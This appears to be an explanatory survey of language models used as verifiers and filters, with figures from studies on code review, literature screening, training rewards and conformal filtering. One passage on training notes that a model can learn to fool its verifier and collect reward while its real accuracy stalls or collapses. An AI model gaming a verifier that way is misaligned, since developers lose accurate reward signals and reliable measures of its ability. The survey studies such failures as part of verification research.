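OpenAI chose to let its code reviewer miss some bugs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how they trained it as part of GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, two of the company's programming models. They accepted "modestly reduced recall" in return for fewer false alarms, because people bypass a noisy tool. They wanted comments that maximise this quantity:

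P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose an uncaught bug wastes an hour, checking a comment takes ten minutes, and the programmer's loss of trust after a false alarm is as bad as losing another ten minutes. The reviewer should then comment only when it is at least 29% likely to be right.

On OpenAI's tests, the newer GPT-5.1-Codex found more of the real bugs than GPT-5, and a larger share of its comments were correct. When GPT-5 saw only the changed lines, it found many serious bugs but raised many false alarms. When it could read the whole codebase and run code, it caught more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms. Training a model specifically for code review improved the results further.

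By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 changes a day from outside OpenAI. Within the company, programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. This figure is only a rough guide to precision, since a programmer can ignore a real bug or make a needless change. It also doesn't account for bugs that the reviewer didn't report. To estimate how many there were, Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer on bugs that an earlier model had found and people had confirmed, so the test would leave out any bugs that both models tend to miss.

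The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes that OpenAI's coding agent wrote entirely by itself. Programmers acted on 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on changes written by people. The reviewer also found a smaller share of the known bugs in model-written code, especially when it had little time to think. The coding agent and the reviewer use the same underlying model, so these differences could reflect the weakness at self-checking that Lu and colleagues found, though the two kinds of code may also contain different bugs. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both kinds of code.

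They set the opposite priority for the automated checks they use in training. There they accept some false alarms to catch as many mistakes as possible, because no programmer has to read them.

### Correct programs judged faulty

Controlled studies usually ask a model to accept or reject a whole program. If it rejects a correct one, that false alarm counts towards its loss rate.

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models a correct and a faulty program for each of more than 700 short tasks. One prompt asked only whether the program met the requirement. A longer one also asked the model to explain any rejection and fix the program. On HumanEval, a set of Python tasks, switching to the longer prompt increased the share of faulty programs that GPT-4o rejected from 98% to 100%, but also increased the share of correct programs it rejected from 26% to 73%.

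In 48% of the wrongful rejections, the models claimed the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would make it fail. In another 14%, they added a requirement that the task didn't contain. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Jin and Chen had warned in an earlier paper, *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025), that frequent false alarms could overwhelm developers and reduce their trust in these tools.

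However, some of the programs labeled correct were wrong. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the experiment with six newer models and checked the answer key. In one task, the program has to find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. Given 5, the supposedly correct program returns 4, but 4! is 24, which isn't divisible by 5.

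Farrag first removed programs that failed stronger tests, then examined all 135 remaining "correct" programs that at least one model had rejected under the longer prompt. At least 77 had real defects, although some of these appeared only with extreme numbers. In another 29 cases the requirement was ambiguous. The corrections lowered the loss rates considerably:

| Prompt | Loss rate after the stronger tests | Loss rate after examining rejections |
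|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 10.6% | 3.7% |
| Verdict, explanation and fix | 16.0% | 5.9% |

The corrected rates may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked for defects mainly among rejected programs and may have missed some in programs that the models accepted. The longer prompt still raised the loss rate, but only by about two percentage points. Both prompts caught about 99% of the faulty programs.

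To compare the newer models with the original five, Farrag also scored them against the uncorrected key. These are the averages:

| Models | Verdict only: catch rate | Verdict only: loss rate | Longer prompt: catch rate | Longer prompt: loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five | 88.5% | 41.9% | 92.1% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's six | 93.2% | 14.9% | 94.4% | 20.3% |

The newer group did better on both rates with either prompt. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model generation, because the two studies used different settings and two of Jin and Chen's five models were fairly small open ones. But most of Farrag's six models are lightweight too, so size probably doesn't explain the whole improvement.

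Current models still differ widely. With the longer prompt and before the final corrections, loss rates ranged from 5% for GLM 5.3 Flash to 27% for GPT-6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of the correct programs, and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6%. Qwen 3.7 Plus rejected 9.4%, about half as many as Qwen 3.8 Flash, a weaker model with a higher version number.

Farrag also tested a coding agent, apparently running GPT-6.2 Astra, that could run programs as well as read them. It rejected all 157 faulty HumanEval programs but also 26 of the 143 correct ones (18%), about twice the average rate for the six models on the same programs. The agent ran commands in 171 of its 300 reviews, but in 168 of these it ran only its own rewritten version of the program, which can't show that the original was faulty. Some of the 26 rejections may have been justified, since this comparison also predates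 the final corrections.

### What a rejection gives the programmer

A rejection is more useful if it comes with a good explanation. In one of Farrag's examples, Claude Haiku reviewed a function meant to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. It showed that the function would keep calling itself with the same arguments when given the inputs 35 and 21, and it supplied a fix that passed the tests. When the six models rejected faulty programs, 93% of their fixes passed.

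Farrag applies the corrected rates to 100 programs, ten of them faulty. With either prompt, a model would reject nearly all ten. The longer prompt would also produce about nine working fixes, but it would raise the number of false alarms from 3.3 to 5.3. About a third of all rejections would then be false alarms, even though the loss rate is only 5.9%, because most of the programs are correct. A programmer who can check the explanation may find the fixes worth the extra false alarms. An automatic system that only blocks rejected code would get the extra false alarms without benefiting from the fixes.

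The programmer does have to check. Among fixes to programs that Farrag still considered correct, 29% failed the tests or didn't run.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Jin and Chen's results might suggest that asking a model to reason makes it a worse reviewer, but the order matters. Their prompt asks for the verdict first and the explanation afterwards. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, tested both orders on designs for computer chips. Each of the 114 designs came in a correct and a faulty version, which Mahmud confirmed by simulation. These are the results for six of the 12 models when the verdict came first:

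| Model | Catch rate | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.5% | 28.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.4% | 11.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 96.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.1% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 13.2% |

GPT-5.4 missed two more faulty designs than GPT-4.1 but rejected 34 fewer correct ones. Haiku 5.5 missed one more than Sonnet 4.6 and rejected 11 fewer correct ones. In both cases the newer model caught slightly fewer faulty designs but was much better at telling good designs from bad. Gemini 3.8 Flash caught the one faulty design that 3.1 Pro had missed but rejected nine more correct ones, so it may just be stricter.

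When Mahmud asked for the reasoning before the verdict and told the models to trace the circuit step by step, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%, mostly because it rejected fewer correct designs. Asking for the same tracing after the verdict didn't help. In 15 responses to the original prompt, a model gave a verdict and then argued for the opposite one. For example, Gemma 4 accepted a circuit and then explained that the circuit computed the wrong function.

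An explanation written after the verdict can't improve that verdict, but an instruction to explain and fix whatever it rejects may push the model towards finding fault. This would fit the results of both studies, although neither tested it directly.

Mahmud also read the wrongful rejections. The models had misapplied rules of the design language, invented requirements or flagged legal but less common constructs. Sometimes a model rejected a faulty design for a similarly mistaken reason. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 rejected a design with a faulty reset, but they cited a legal construct as the fault and never mentioned the reset. These rejections count as catches, though they would send an engineer to the wrong part of the design.

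### Screening by people and by models

Evaluations of screening measure sensitivity, the share of relevant studies that the screener keeps (1 minus the loss rate), and specificity, the share of irrelevant studies that it discards (the catch rate).

People lose relevant studies too. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao et al., 2025) compared graduate-level researchers with otto-SR, a system built on language models, using 32,357 search results from five reviews. The researchers lost 18.3% of the relevant studies and otto-SR lost 3.3%. The researchers screened out 98.1% of the irrelevant studies and otto-SR screened out 97.9%, so otto-SR did not lose fewer relevant studies by keeping many more irrelevant ones.

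Those results are for a purpose-built system. In *The Systematic Assessment of GPT 5 versus Expert reviewers (SAGE) study*, Pietrancosta, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 Pro simple prompts through the ordinary ChatGPT interface and tested it on five of their own earlier reviews. On abstracts, it lost 20% of the relevant studies and caught 85% of the irrelevant ones, which they consider roughly comparable to human screeners. On full articles, it caught 99% of the irrelevant ones but lost 54% of the relevant ones, far more than people typically do. In both cases they counted the original reviewers' decisions as correct, so some of the apparent losses may have been human mistakes.

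### Newer models on the same abstracts

Godhwani and Benrimoh (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER*, ran several models on the abstracts from two mental health reviews. The search for the first review had found 821 abstracts, 63 of them from studies included in the finished review. The search for the second had found 7,741, of which only 71 were from included studies.

| Model | Review 1: relevant studies lost | Review 1: catch rate | Review 2: relevant studies lost | Review 2: catch rate |
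|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 18 of 63 (29%) | 80% | 38 of 71 (54%) | 82% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 63 (0%) | 79% | 14 of 71 (20%) | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 6 of 63 (10%) | 89% | 34 of 71 (48%) | 98% |

GPT-5 did better than the older GPT-4o-mini on both rates in both reviews, although in the second review it lost only four fewer relevant studies, which could be due to chance. GPT-5-mini, which is a closer match to GPT-4o-mini in type, lost far fewer relevant studies than GPT-4o-mini in both reviews. Its catch rate was about the same in the first review and higher in the second.

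The choice between GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini is a trade-off. In the second review, they distinguished relevant from irrelevant abstracts about equally well (d′ was about 2.0 for GPT-5 and 2.2 for GPT-5-mini), but GPT-5 was much stricter. It discarded 454 more irrelevant abstracts than GPT-5-mini, but also 20 more relevant ones.

If the abstracts were possible bugs for a programmer to check, GPT-5 might be the better filter, since 16% of what it kept was relevant, compared with 8% for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini is clearly better for a systematic review, because a person could read the 454 extra abstracts in under four hours and recover 20 studies. This estimate uses the average of 30 seconds per abstract that Godhwani and Benrimoh cite for an experienced screener.

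Rewording the prompt can cause an even larger shift. For the second review, Godhwani and Benrimoh reorganised the criteria and worded them to favour keeping an abstract. Grok 4 Fast then missed 11 of the 71 relevant studies instead of 40, but it kept 1,896 irrelevant ones instead of 159. At 30 seconds each, the additional abstracts would take about 14 hours to read, or half an hour for each relevant study recovered. The new prompt mainly made the model less strict, since its ability to tell relevant studies from irrelevant ones didn't improve (d′ went from about 1.9 to 1.7).

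Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues (2026), in *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*, had four models screen 790 references from a review of stem cell treatment after heart attacks. With 100 references in each prompt, the models did much better than in the mental health reviews:

| Model | Loss rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3% | 98% |
| GPT-5 mini | 1% | 96% |
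| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% | 93% |

GPT-5 was again stricter than GPT-5 mini. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than Flash on both rates. An earlier version of the review was already public, so the models may have seen its conclusions in training, which could have made the task easier. The number of references in a prompt also affected some models. GPT-5 mini missed about half of the relevant references when it judged 400 at once.

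Earlier comparisons show that a newer model can be either stricter or more lenient than its predecessor. On one dataset in *Evaluating the effectiveness of large language models in abstract screening*, GPT-4 was stricter than GPT-3.5. It caught 86% of the irrelevant abstracts instead of 47%, but lost 19% of the relevant ones instead of 3%. These rates give similar values of d′ (2.0 for GPT-4 and 1.8 for GPT-3.5), so the models differed mostly in strictness rather than in their ability to tell relevant abstracts from irrelevant ones. On another of the study's datasets, GPT-4 was more lenient. GPT-3.5 caught every irrelevant abstract but lost 68% of the relevant ones, while GPT-4 caught 90% and lost 7%.

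In other comparisons, the newer model did better on one rate without clearly doing worse on the other. *GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo in Title and Abstract Screening* reports that the newer model had a higher catch rate and a similar loss rate on studies of sepsis. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, Llama 4 Scout lost 20% of the relevant studies and Llama 3.3 lost 32.5%, with similar precision. The reviewers still considered neither model good enough to exclude studies without a person's agreement.

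The share of relevant studies a model misses can depend more on the review than on the model. GPT-5 missed 10% of the relevant studies in one of Godhwani and Benrimoh's reviews and 48% in the other. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 1*, a survey of AI in health economics, likewise concludes that results vary more between reviews than between models. It cites one evaluation in which GPT-4 missed about 4% of relevant studies and another in which GPT-4 missed 58%. A model's low miss rate on a past review is therefore weak evidence that it will miss few studies in a new one.

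### Checking the discarded studies

A few researchers have examined cases where a model and the human screeners disagreed. The software guide *Comparing reasoning models for screening* tested three OpenAI models on studies of FRIENDS, a programme to prevent anxiety in children. GPT-4o-mini kept all the relevant studies and 66 irrelevant ones. GPT-5-mini kept 49 irrelevant studies and GPT-5.1 kept 41, but each excluded one relevant study.

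The study that the newer models lost was a discussion paper with no results of its own, a type the prompt had told the models to exclude, and the two human coders had disagreed about it. If the newer models were right to exclude it, there was no trade-off, and they were simply better at discarding irrelevant studies.

Fagerberg and colleagues checked disagreements more systematically. When GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted the original label in all ten of its runs, two trained reviewers rechecked the reference. They changed five of the original 98 "relevant" labels to "irrelevant". These changes matter a great deal when loss rates are this low, because without them a model that discarded all five references would have appeared to lose about five percentage points more. But the reviewers rechecked only references where one of those two models had consistently contradicted the label, so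 the resulting scores may slightly favour those models.

Cao and colleagues also had two people review every discrepancy when they used otto-SR to repeat and update 12 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation known for rigorous systematic reviews. In at least half of the reviews, otto-SR did not wrongly exclude any studies. Across all 12, it found 114 eligible studies, compared with the original reviewers' 64. Some of the additional studies may have appeared after the original searches, but anyone who treated the original lists as complete would have counted every additional study as the model's mistake. With the new analyses, the result became statistically significant in two reviews and was no longer significant in one.

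A model can also rank the abstracts instead of discarding any, so that people read the most promising ones first. Garrison (2026) tested this with GPT-5 on several Cochrane reviews. Some studies included in the finished reviews ranked low, so a person who stopped partway down the list would have missed them. Garrison concludes that people still need to read every abstract.

Cochrane and three other organisations that set standards for such reviews have taken a similar position, according to *Faster but Not Truer*. They support using a model as a second screener, with a person settling disagreements, but not as the only screener. A person still has to read every abstract, so this saves at most the second reader's time. But it makes screening more like code review, because a person can overrule the model when it wrongly rejects a study.

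## Choosing and running a model as a filter

Programmers and medical reviewers need different filters because the same mistake costs them different amounts. A simple rule turns those costs into a decision:

value of a filter = wrong answers removed × cost of a wrong answer − right answers removed × worth of a right answer

To choose between filters, we need to know only the harm from a wrong answer divided by the benefit from a right one, which we can call the harm-benefit ratio.

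### Two filters and a third choice

Two models that wrote checking programs for *VerifierBench* show how the rule works. GPT-5.6 Sol's programs caught 96.0% of wrong solutions and lost 43.2% of right ones, while Kimi K3's caught 83.2% and lost 29.8%. At those rates, they would remove the following from 1,000 answers:

| Right before filtering | Sol: wrong removed | Sol: right removed | Kimi K3: wrong removed | Kimi K3: right removed |
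|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 480 | 216 | 416 | 149 |
| 900 | 96 | 389 | 83 | 268 |

If half of the answers are right, Sol removes 64 more wrong answers than Kimi K3 but also 67 more right ones. In that case, Sol is the better filter if keeping a wrong answer does more than about 1.05 (67/64) times as much harm as discarding a right one. If 90% are right, Sol removes only about 13 more wrong answers but about 121 more right ones, and the threshold rises to about 9.4.

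Using no filter may also be the best choice. The table gives the range of cost ratios for which each choice is best.

| Right before filtering | No filter | Kimi K3 | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 0.36 | 0.36 to 1.05 | above 1.05 |
| 90% | below 3.2 | 3.2 to 9.4 | above 9.4 |

At a cost ratio of 2, it is best to filter the weaker solver's answers with Sol but leave the stronger solver's answers unfiltered because of the base-rate effect.

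These thresholds are approximate. The real catch rates are probably a little higher, because a system that keeps only accepted solutions would also remove wrong solutions on which a program crashed.

The rule also treats every right answer as equally valuable. If a task needs only one right answer, a filter that discards right answers does harm only when it discards all of them. Many of the programs in that benchmark rejected every solution to their task.

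If a filter gives scores instead of verdicts, the same rule sets its cutoff. A stricter cutoff is worthwhile as long as the number of extra right answers it discards for each extra wrong one it catches is below the cost ratio.

### Drawing a new answer after each rejection

The rule assumes that rejected answers are gone for good. If the system can ask the solver for a new answer instead, a rejected right answer costs only computing time. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for the chance of ending up with a right answer after at most N attempts:

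chance of a right answer = precision × (1 − (1 − acceptance rate)^N)

The acceptance rate is the share of all answers, right and wrong, that the filter accepts. The next table applies the formula to a solver that is right half the time.

| Attempts allowed | With Sol's rates | With Kimi K3's rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 35% |
| 2 | 48% | 55% |
| 4 | 71% | 72% |
| 5 | 78% | 76% |
| 10 | 91% | 80% |
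| No limit | 93% | 81% |

Kimi K3's rates give better results with up to four attempts, and Sol's do with five or more. With enough attempts, the loss rate matters little, but wrong acceptances still limit the result to the filter's precision, which is also why Lu and colleagues base their verifier gain on precision. The formula assumes every attempt has the same chance of passing. If some programs reject everything, the real results would be worse than the formula predicts.

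Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, drew attention to this ceiling when many researchers hoped that weak models could match strong ones by trying repeatedly. They filtered programs with the original tests from two sets of short coding tasks, then used much larger sets of tests to check which programs were correct. Among the programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. If a strong model's first attempts are correct more often than a weak model's passing programs, the weak model can't catch up, no matter how many times it retries.

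Stroebl and colleagues also gave each right program one point and deducted points for each wrong one that passed. When the deduction was four points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they analysed this way. When the deduction was large enough, the best number was zero. The models solved easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts went to hard tasks, where a passing program was more likely to be wrong.

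Iyengar's results for one of the same task sets seem to show the opposite. Only 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the original tests, but 31% of GPT-4o's did. Both findings can be true because they use different denominators. If a weak model gets 10% of its programs right and 1.5% of its wrong ones pass, about 12% of its passing programs are wrong. If a strong model gets 90% right and 31% of its wrong ones pass, only about 3% of its passing programs are wrong.

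Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) later proved in *ROC-n-reroll* that a system's accuracy from redrawing depends on exactly how the verifier's two error rates trade off as its cutoff moves. Results from a few attempts therefore don't reliably predict results from many.

Wrong acceptances are especially damaging when the solver rarely succeeds. Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, tested a way of giving more attempts to problems that a related model had solved. On problem sets where only 1% to 9% of attempts succeeded, a verifier that rejected 20% of right answers barely reduced the benefit. A verifier that accepted 2% of wrong answers reduced it by about 40%, and at 5% the benefit almost disappeared. At the 5% rate, a problem that the solver can never get right has a 56% chance of having a wrong answer accepted within 16 attempts.

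Taking a majority vote among judges doesn't always filter answers better than asking one. Iyengar used eight language-model judges and took the majority verdict of nine calls, each to a randomly chosen judge. On competition mathematics, the majority verdict accepted 95.5% of right answers, up from 93.1% with one call, but also 53.4% of wrong ones, up from 50.7%. A third of the wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges, so more votes mostly repeated the same mistake. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the majority verdict accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than one call did.

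### Deleting rejected answers or giving them to a person

If the system makes only one attempt and deletes what the filter rejects, any correct answer the filter rejects is lost. Iyengar tested a coding agent on real software bugs. It fixed 32.5% of them without a filter and 25.1% when a language model rejected doubtful fixes, so the filter discarded about 23% of the correct fixes. The test scored a wrong fix the same as no fix, which makes the cost ratio zero, so no filter could improve the score on a single attempt. A filter might still be worthwhile for a company that would have to clean up after a wrong fix. When the agent had several attempts, the filter improved the results even under the same scoring.

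A person who checks the rejected answers can rescue the right ones, as in code review and in screening with a second human reader, but this takes time. If 90% of 1,000 answers are right, the person has about 485 rejections to check at Sol's rates and about 351 at Kimi K3's. Sol catches about 13 more wrong answers, and each takes roughly ten extra checks. If half the answers are right, each extra catch takes only two extra checks. When the person reliably spots the right answers and doesn't simply agree with the filter, the filter's strictness should depend on how long a check takes rather than how much a right answer is worth.

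### Verifier errors in training

In reinforcement learning, a model earns a reward for each answer that a verifier accepts, and both kinds of error distort what it learns. Common methods compare several answers to the same question. If the errors are random, a right answer earns an average reward of 1 minus the loss rate, and a wrong answer earns 1 minus the catch rate. The difference between them is:

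strength of the learning signal = catch rate − loss rate

*VerifierBench* also scores programs this way, so Sol and Kimi K3 score almost the same. But an average over tasks doesn't show when a program rejects every answer to a question, in which case all the answers earn the same reward and the model being trained learns nothing from that question.

*Checking the Checkers*, the October 2026 review of 58 studies, finds that random errors mostly slow learning down. One model reached 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% after training with correct rewards. But another model's training collapsed when 30% were reversed. Wrong acceptances seem to do more harm than wrong rejections. In a study of programming with a signal of 30 points, a model scored 20.8 with correct rewards, 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections, and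 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances. This evidence comes from a narrow range of models, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

Verifiers that use fixed rules to compare a final answer with a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers. The review cites losses of 7% to 14% of correct answers in mathematics and 42% to 65% in general science, where a correct answer can be phrased in more ways. Language models used as verifiers more often err by accepting wrong answers. Some verifiers can also be fooled, and a model that learns to fool one during training may receive more reward while its real accuracy stalls or collapses.

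### Auditing what the filter rejects

People rarely notice a high loss rate because they usually inspect only the answers the filter accepted. Users can't complain about losing a correct answer they never saw. Measuring the loss requires checking a random sample of the rejected answers.

Suppose a filter has rejected 200 answers, and a reviewer checks 50 of them and finds that 10 are right. That is 20% of the sample, so about 40 of the 200 rejected answers were probably right. The 95% interval runs from roughly 22 to 66. To calculate it, we can add about two right and two wrong answers to the sample before using the standard formula, which is unreliable for small samples. This gives 22% plus or minus 11 points. (The interval is slightly too wide here, because the reviewer checked a quarter of all the rejected answers.)

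This may be precise enough for a decision. If the filter removed 40 right answers and 160 wrong ones, it is worth using when the cost ratio is above 0.25. At the top of the interval, with 66 right and 134 wrong, the threshold rises to 0.49. Anyone whose cost ratio is above 0.49 can keep the filter without checking more answers.

The loss rate also depends on how many right answers the filter kept, so it differs from the 20%. If the filter kept 760, it lost 40 of 800 right answers, or 5%, with an interval of about 3% to 8%. Even if the reviewer had found no right answers in the sample, there could still be about a dozen among the 200 rejected answers. Mixing in some accepted answers and hiding the verdicts also helps, because a reviewer who knows that the filter rejected everything in the sample may look harder for faults.

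Audits can find large losses of correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* cites an audit of 226,000 answers that a rule-based verifier had rejected, of which 38.5% were right. Most of these differed from the key only in language, format or notation. The researchers then had a small model recheck rejected answers during training. This improved the trained model's results by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. They did not report how many wrong answers the second check let through. In another study, a second verifier checked about 10% of rejections during training to keep the estimated loss rate up to date.

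### Correcting a measured accuracy

Developers also use verifiers to estimate how often a model is right, and both errors bias the estimate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening tests in 1978:

true share right = (share accepted − (1 − catch rate)) / (catch rate − loss rate)

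Lee and colleagues describe a verifier that catches 70% of wrong answers and loses 10% of right ones. It accepts 54% of the answers from a model that is right 40% of the time, and 84% from a model that is right 90% of the time. Without a correction, these acceptance rates overstate the weaker model's accuracy and understate the stronger one's, shrinking the gap from 50 points to 30. The formula recovers the true figures: (0.54 − 0.30)/0.60 = 40% and (0.84 − 0.30)/0.60 = 90%. It doesn't identify which answers are wrong, so it can't restore any that a filter has removed.

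The two error rates have to be measured on answers that people have checked, and the uncertainty in those rates carries over to the corrected accuracy. Suppose people check 100 right and 100 wrong answers to measure this verifier's rates. Lee and colleagues' formula then gives the weaker model a corrected accuracy of 40%, plus or minus about 10 points, however many answers the verifier judges. If people instead checked 200 random answers from that model and ignored the verifier, the margin would be about seven points.

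The correction is therefore most useful when the verifier is very accurate or when developers can reuse its measured rates for many models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing the rates assumes they stay the same for every model, an assumption that failed badly in Zhou and colleagues' tests. The estimate also becomes unstable when the catch rate is close to the loss rate, because the formula then divides by a number near zero.

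In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the correction reduced the measured difference between two experimental conditions from 11.3 percentage points to 3.2. A language model's separate ratings of the same items gave a difference of 7.0 points, so the corrected figure was only slightly closer to that estimate than the original was. If a judge reports no failures, as happened in *Catching One in Five*, the correction can't put any limit on the true failure rate, and people have to check some of the cases.

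### Filters with a guarantee

Conformal methods choose a filter's cutoff to meet a stated target. In a common version, the system splits each reply into claims and scores how well the evidence supports each one. Developers first score a set of replies whose claims they have already checked, and note the highest-scoring unsupported claim in each reply. They then set the cutoff high enough to remove every unsupported claim from, say, 95% of these replies. If new replies resemble the checked ones, at least 95% of them should contain no unsupported claims after filtering.

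An empty reply contains no unsupported claims, so it counts as a success. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, tested the method on GPT-6 Luna with 60 questions from each of three sets, after the model had searched for evidence. These are the approximate results per 100 questions from Natural Questions, calculated from their averages:

| Target | Replies with any claims left | All remaining claims supported | Some claims unsupported |
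|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 | 65 | 35 |
| 80% | 79 | 62 | 17 |
| 90% | 51 | 43 | 8 |
| 95% | 17 | 15 | 2 |

At the 95% target, 83 of every 100 questions got no answer. The filter met its target only because of these empty replies, since just 89% of the answers it did give were fully supported. The 80% target was a much better compromise, as it halved the number of faulty replies and lost only about three fully supported ones. Going from 90% to 95% removed about six more faulty replies but lost 28 good ones, which is worthwhile only if a faulty reply is more than about 4.6 times as harmful as losing a good one.

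Rehman and Yeh set each cutoff using only 30 checked replies. With so few, the cutoff for the 95% target has to equal the highest score given to any unsupported claim in the set, so one unsupported claim with a high score can make the filter extremely strict. GPT-6 Luna judged whether the evidence supported its own claims, and it may have been too lenient. The results were less drastic on the TriviaQA trivia questions, where 51% of replies kept at least one claim at the 95% target.

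The guarantee can fail when the solver changes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, set the cutoff with claims written by GPT-4 and then filtered claims written by Qwen3-4B. The share of replies without false claims could then fall below the target, especially in mathematics. Plausible false claims that were absent from the checked set had a similar effect. Adding some such claims to the checked set restored the guarantee but left many more replies empty.

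Chen and colleagues also found that larger models were not reliably better at scoring claims. Larger Llama models kept more of the true claims than smaller ones, but larger Qwen3 models did worse. A small model built only to judge whether a text supports a claim matched or beat the language models while using less than a hundredth of the computation.

### Retesting after an upgrade

A filter needs retesting whenever the solver changes, but it may not need replacing. Iyengar compared how 19 reward models, which score answers, rated wrong answers from two sizes of Llama 3.1. With the same cutoff for both sizes, 16 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often. When Iyengar reset the cutoffs so that 90% of each model's right answers passed, only nine did, about as many as expected by chance. Resetting the cutoff after an upgrade may be enough for a filter that gives scores.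 A fixed set of program tests has no cutoff to reset, so developers may need to write new tests.

A small trial on the actual task is a better guide than a general rule. Iyengar used such trials to choose the solver, the number of attempts, the number of judge calls or the cutoff. In every setting, some version of the trial method came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice on new tasks. Each fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, fell at least 2.5 points short in some setting.

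To compare an old filter with a new one, developers can run both on the same answers from the current solver. Only the answers on which the filters disagree affect the choice, because those that both keep or both remove add the same amount to each filter's value. Suppose the filters disagree on 80 of 1,000 answers. The new filter alone removes 24 wrong answers and 36 right ones, while the old filter alone removes 5 wrong answers and 15 right ones. The new filter therefore removes 19 more wrong answers and 21 more right ones, so it is better only if the cost ratio is above about 1.1. People have to check only the 80 answers, and the same comparison works for a new prompt or cutoff.
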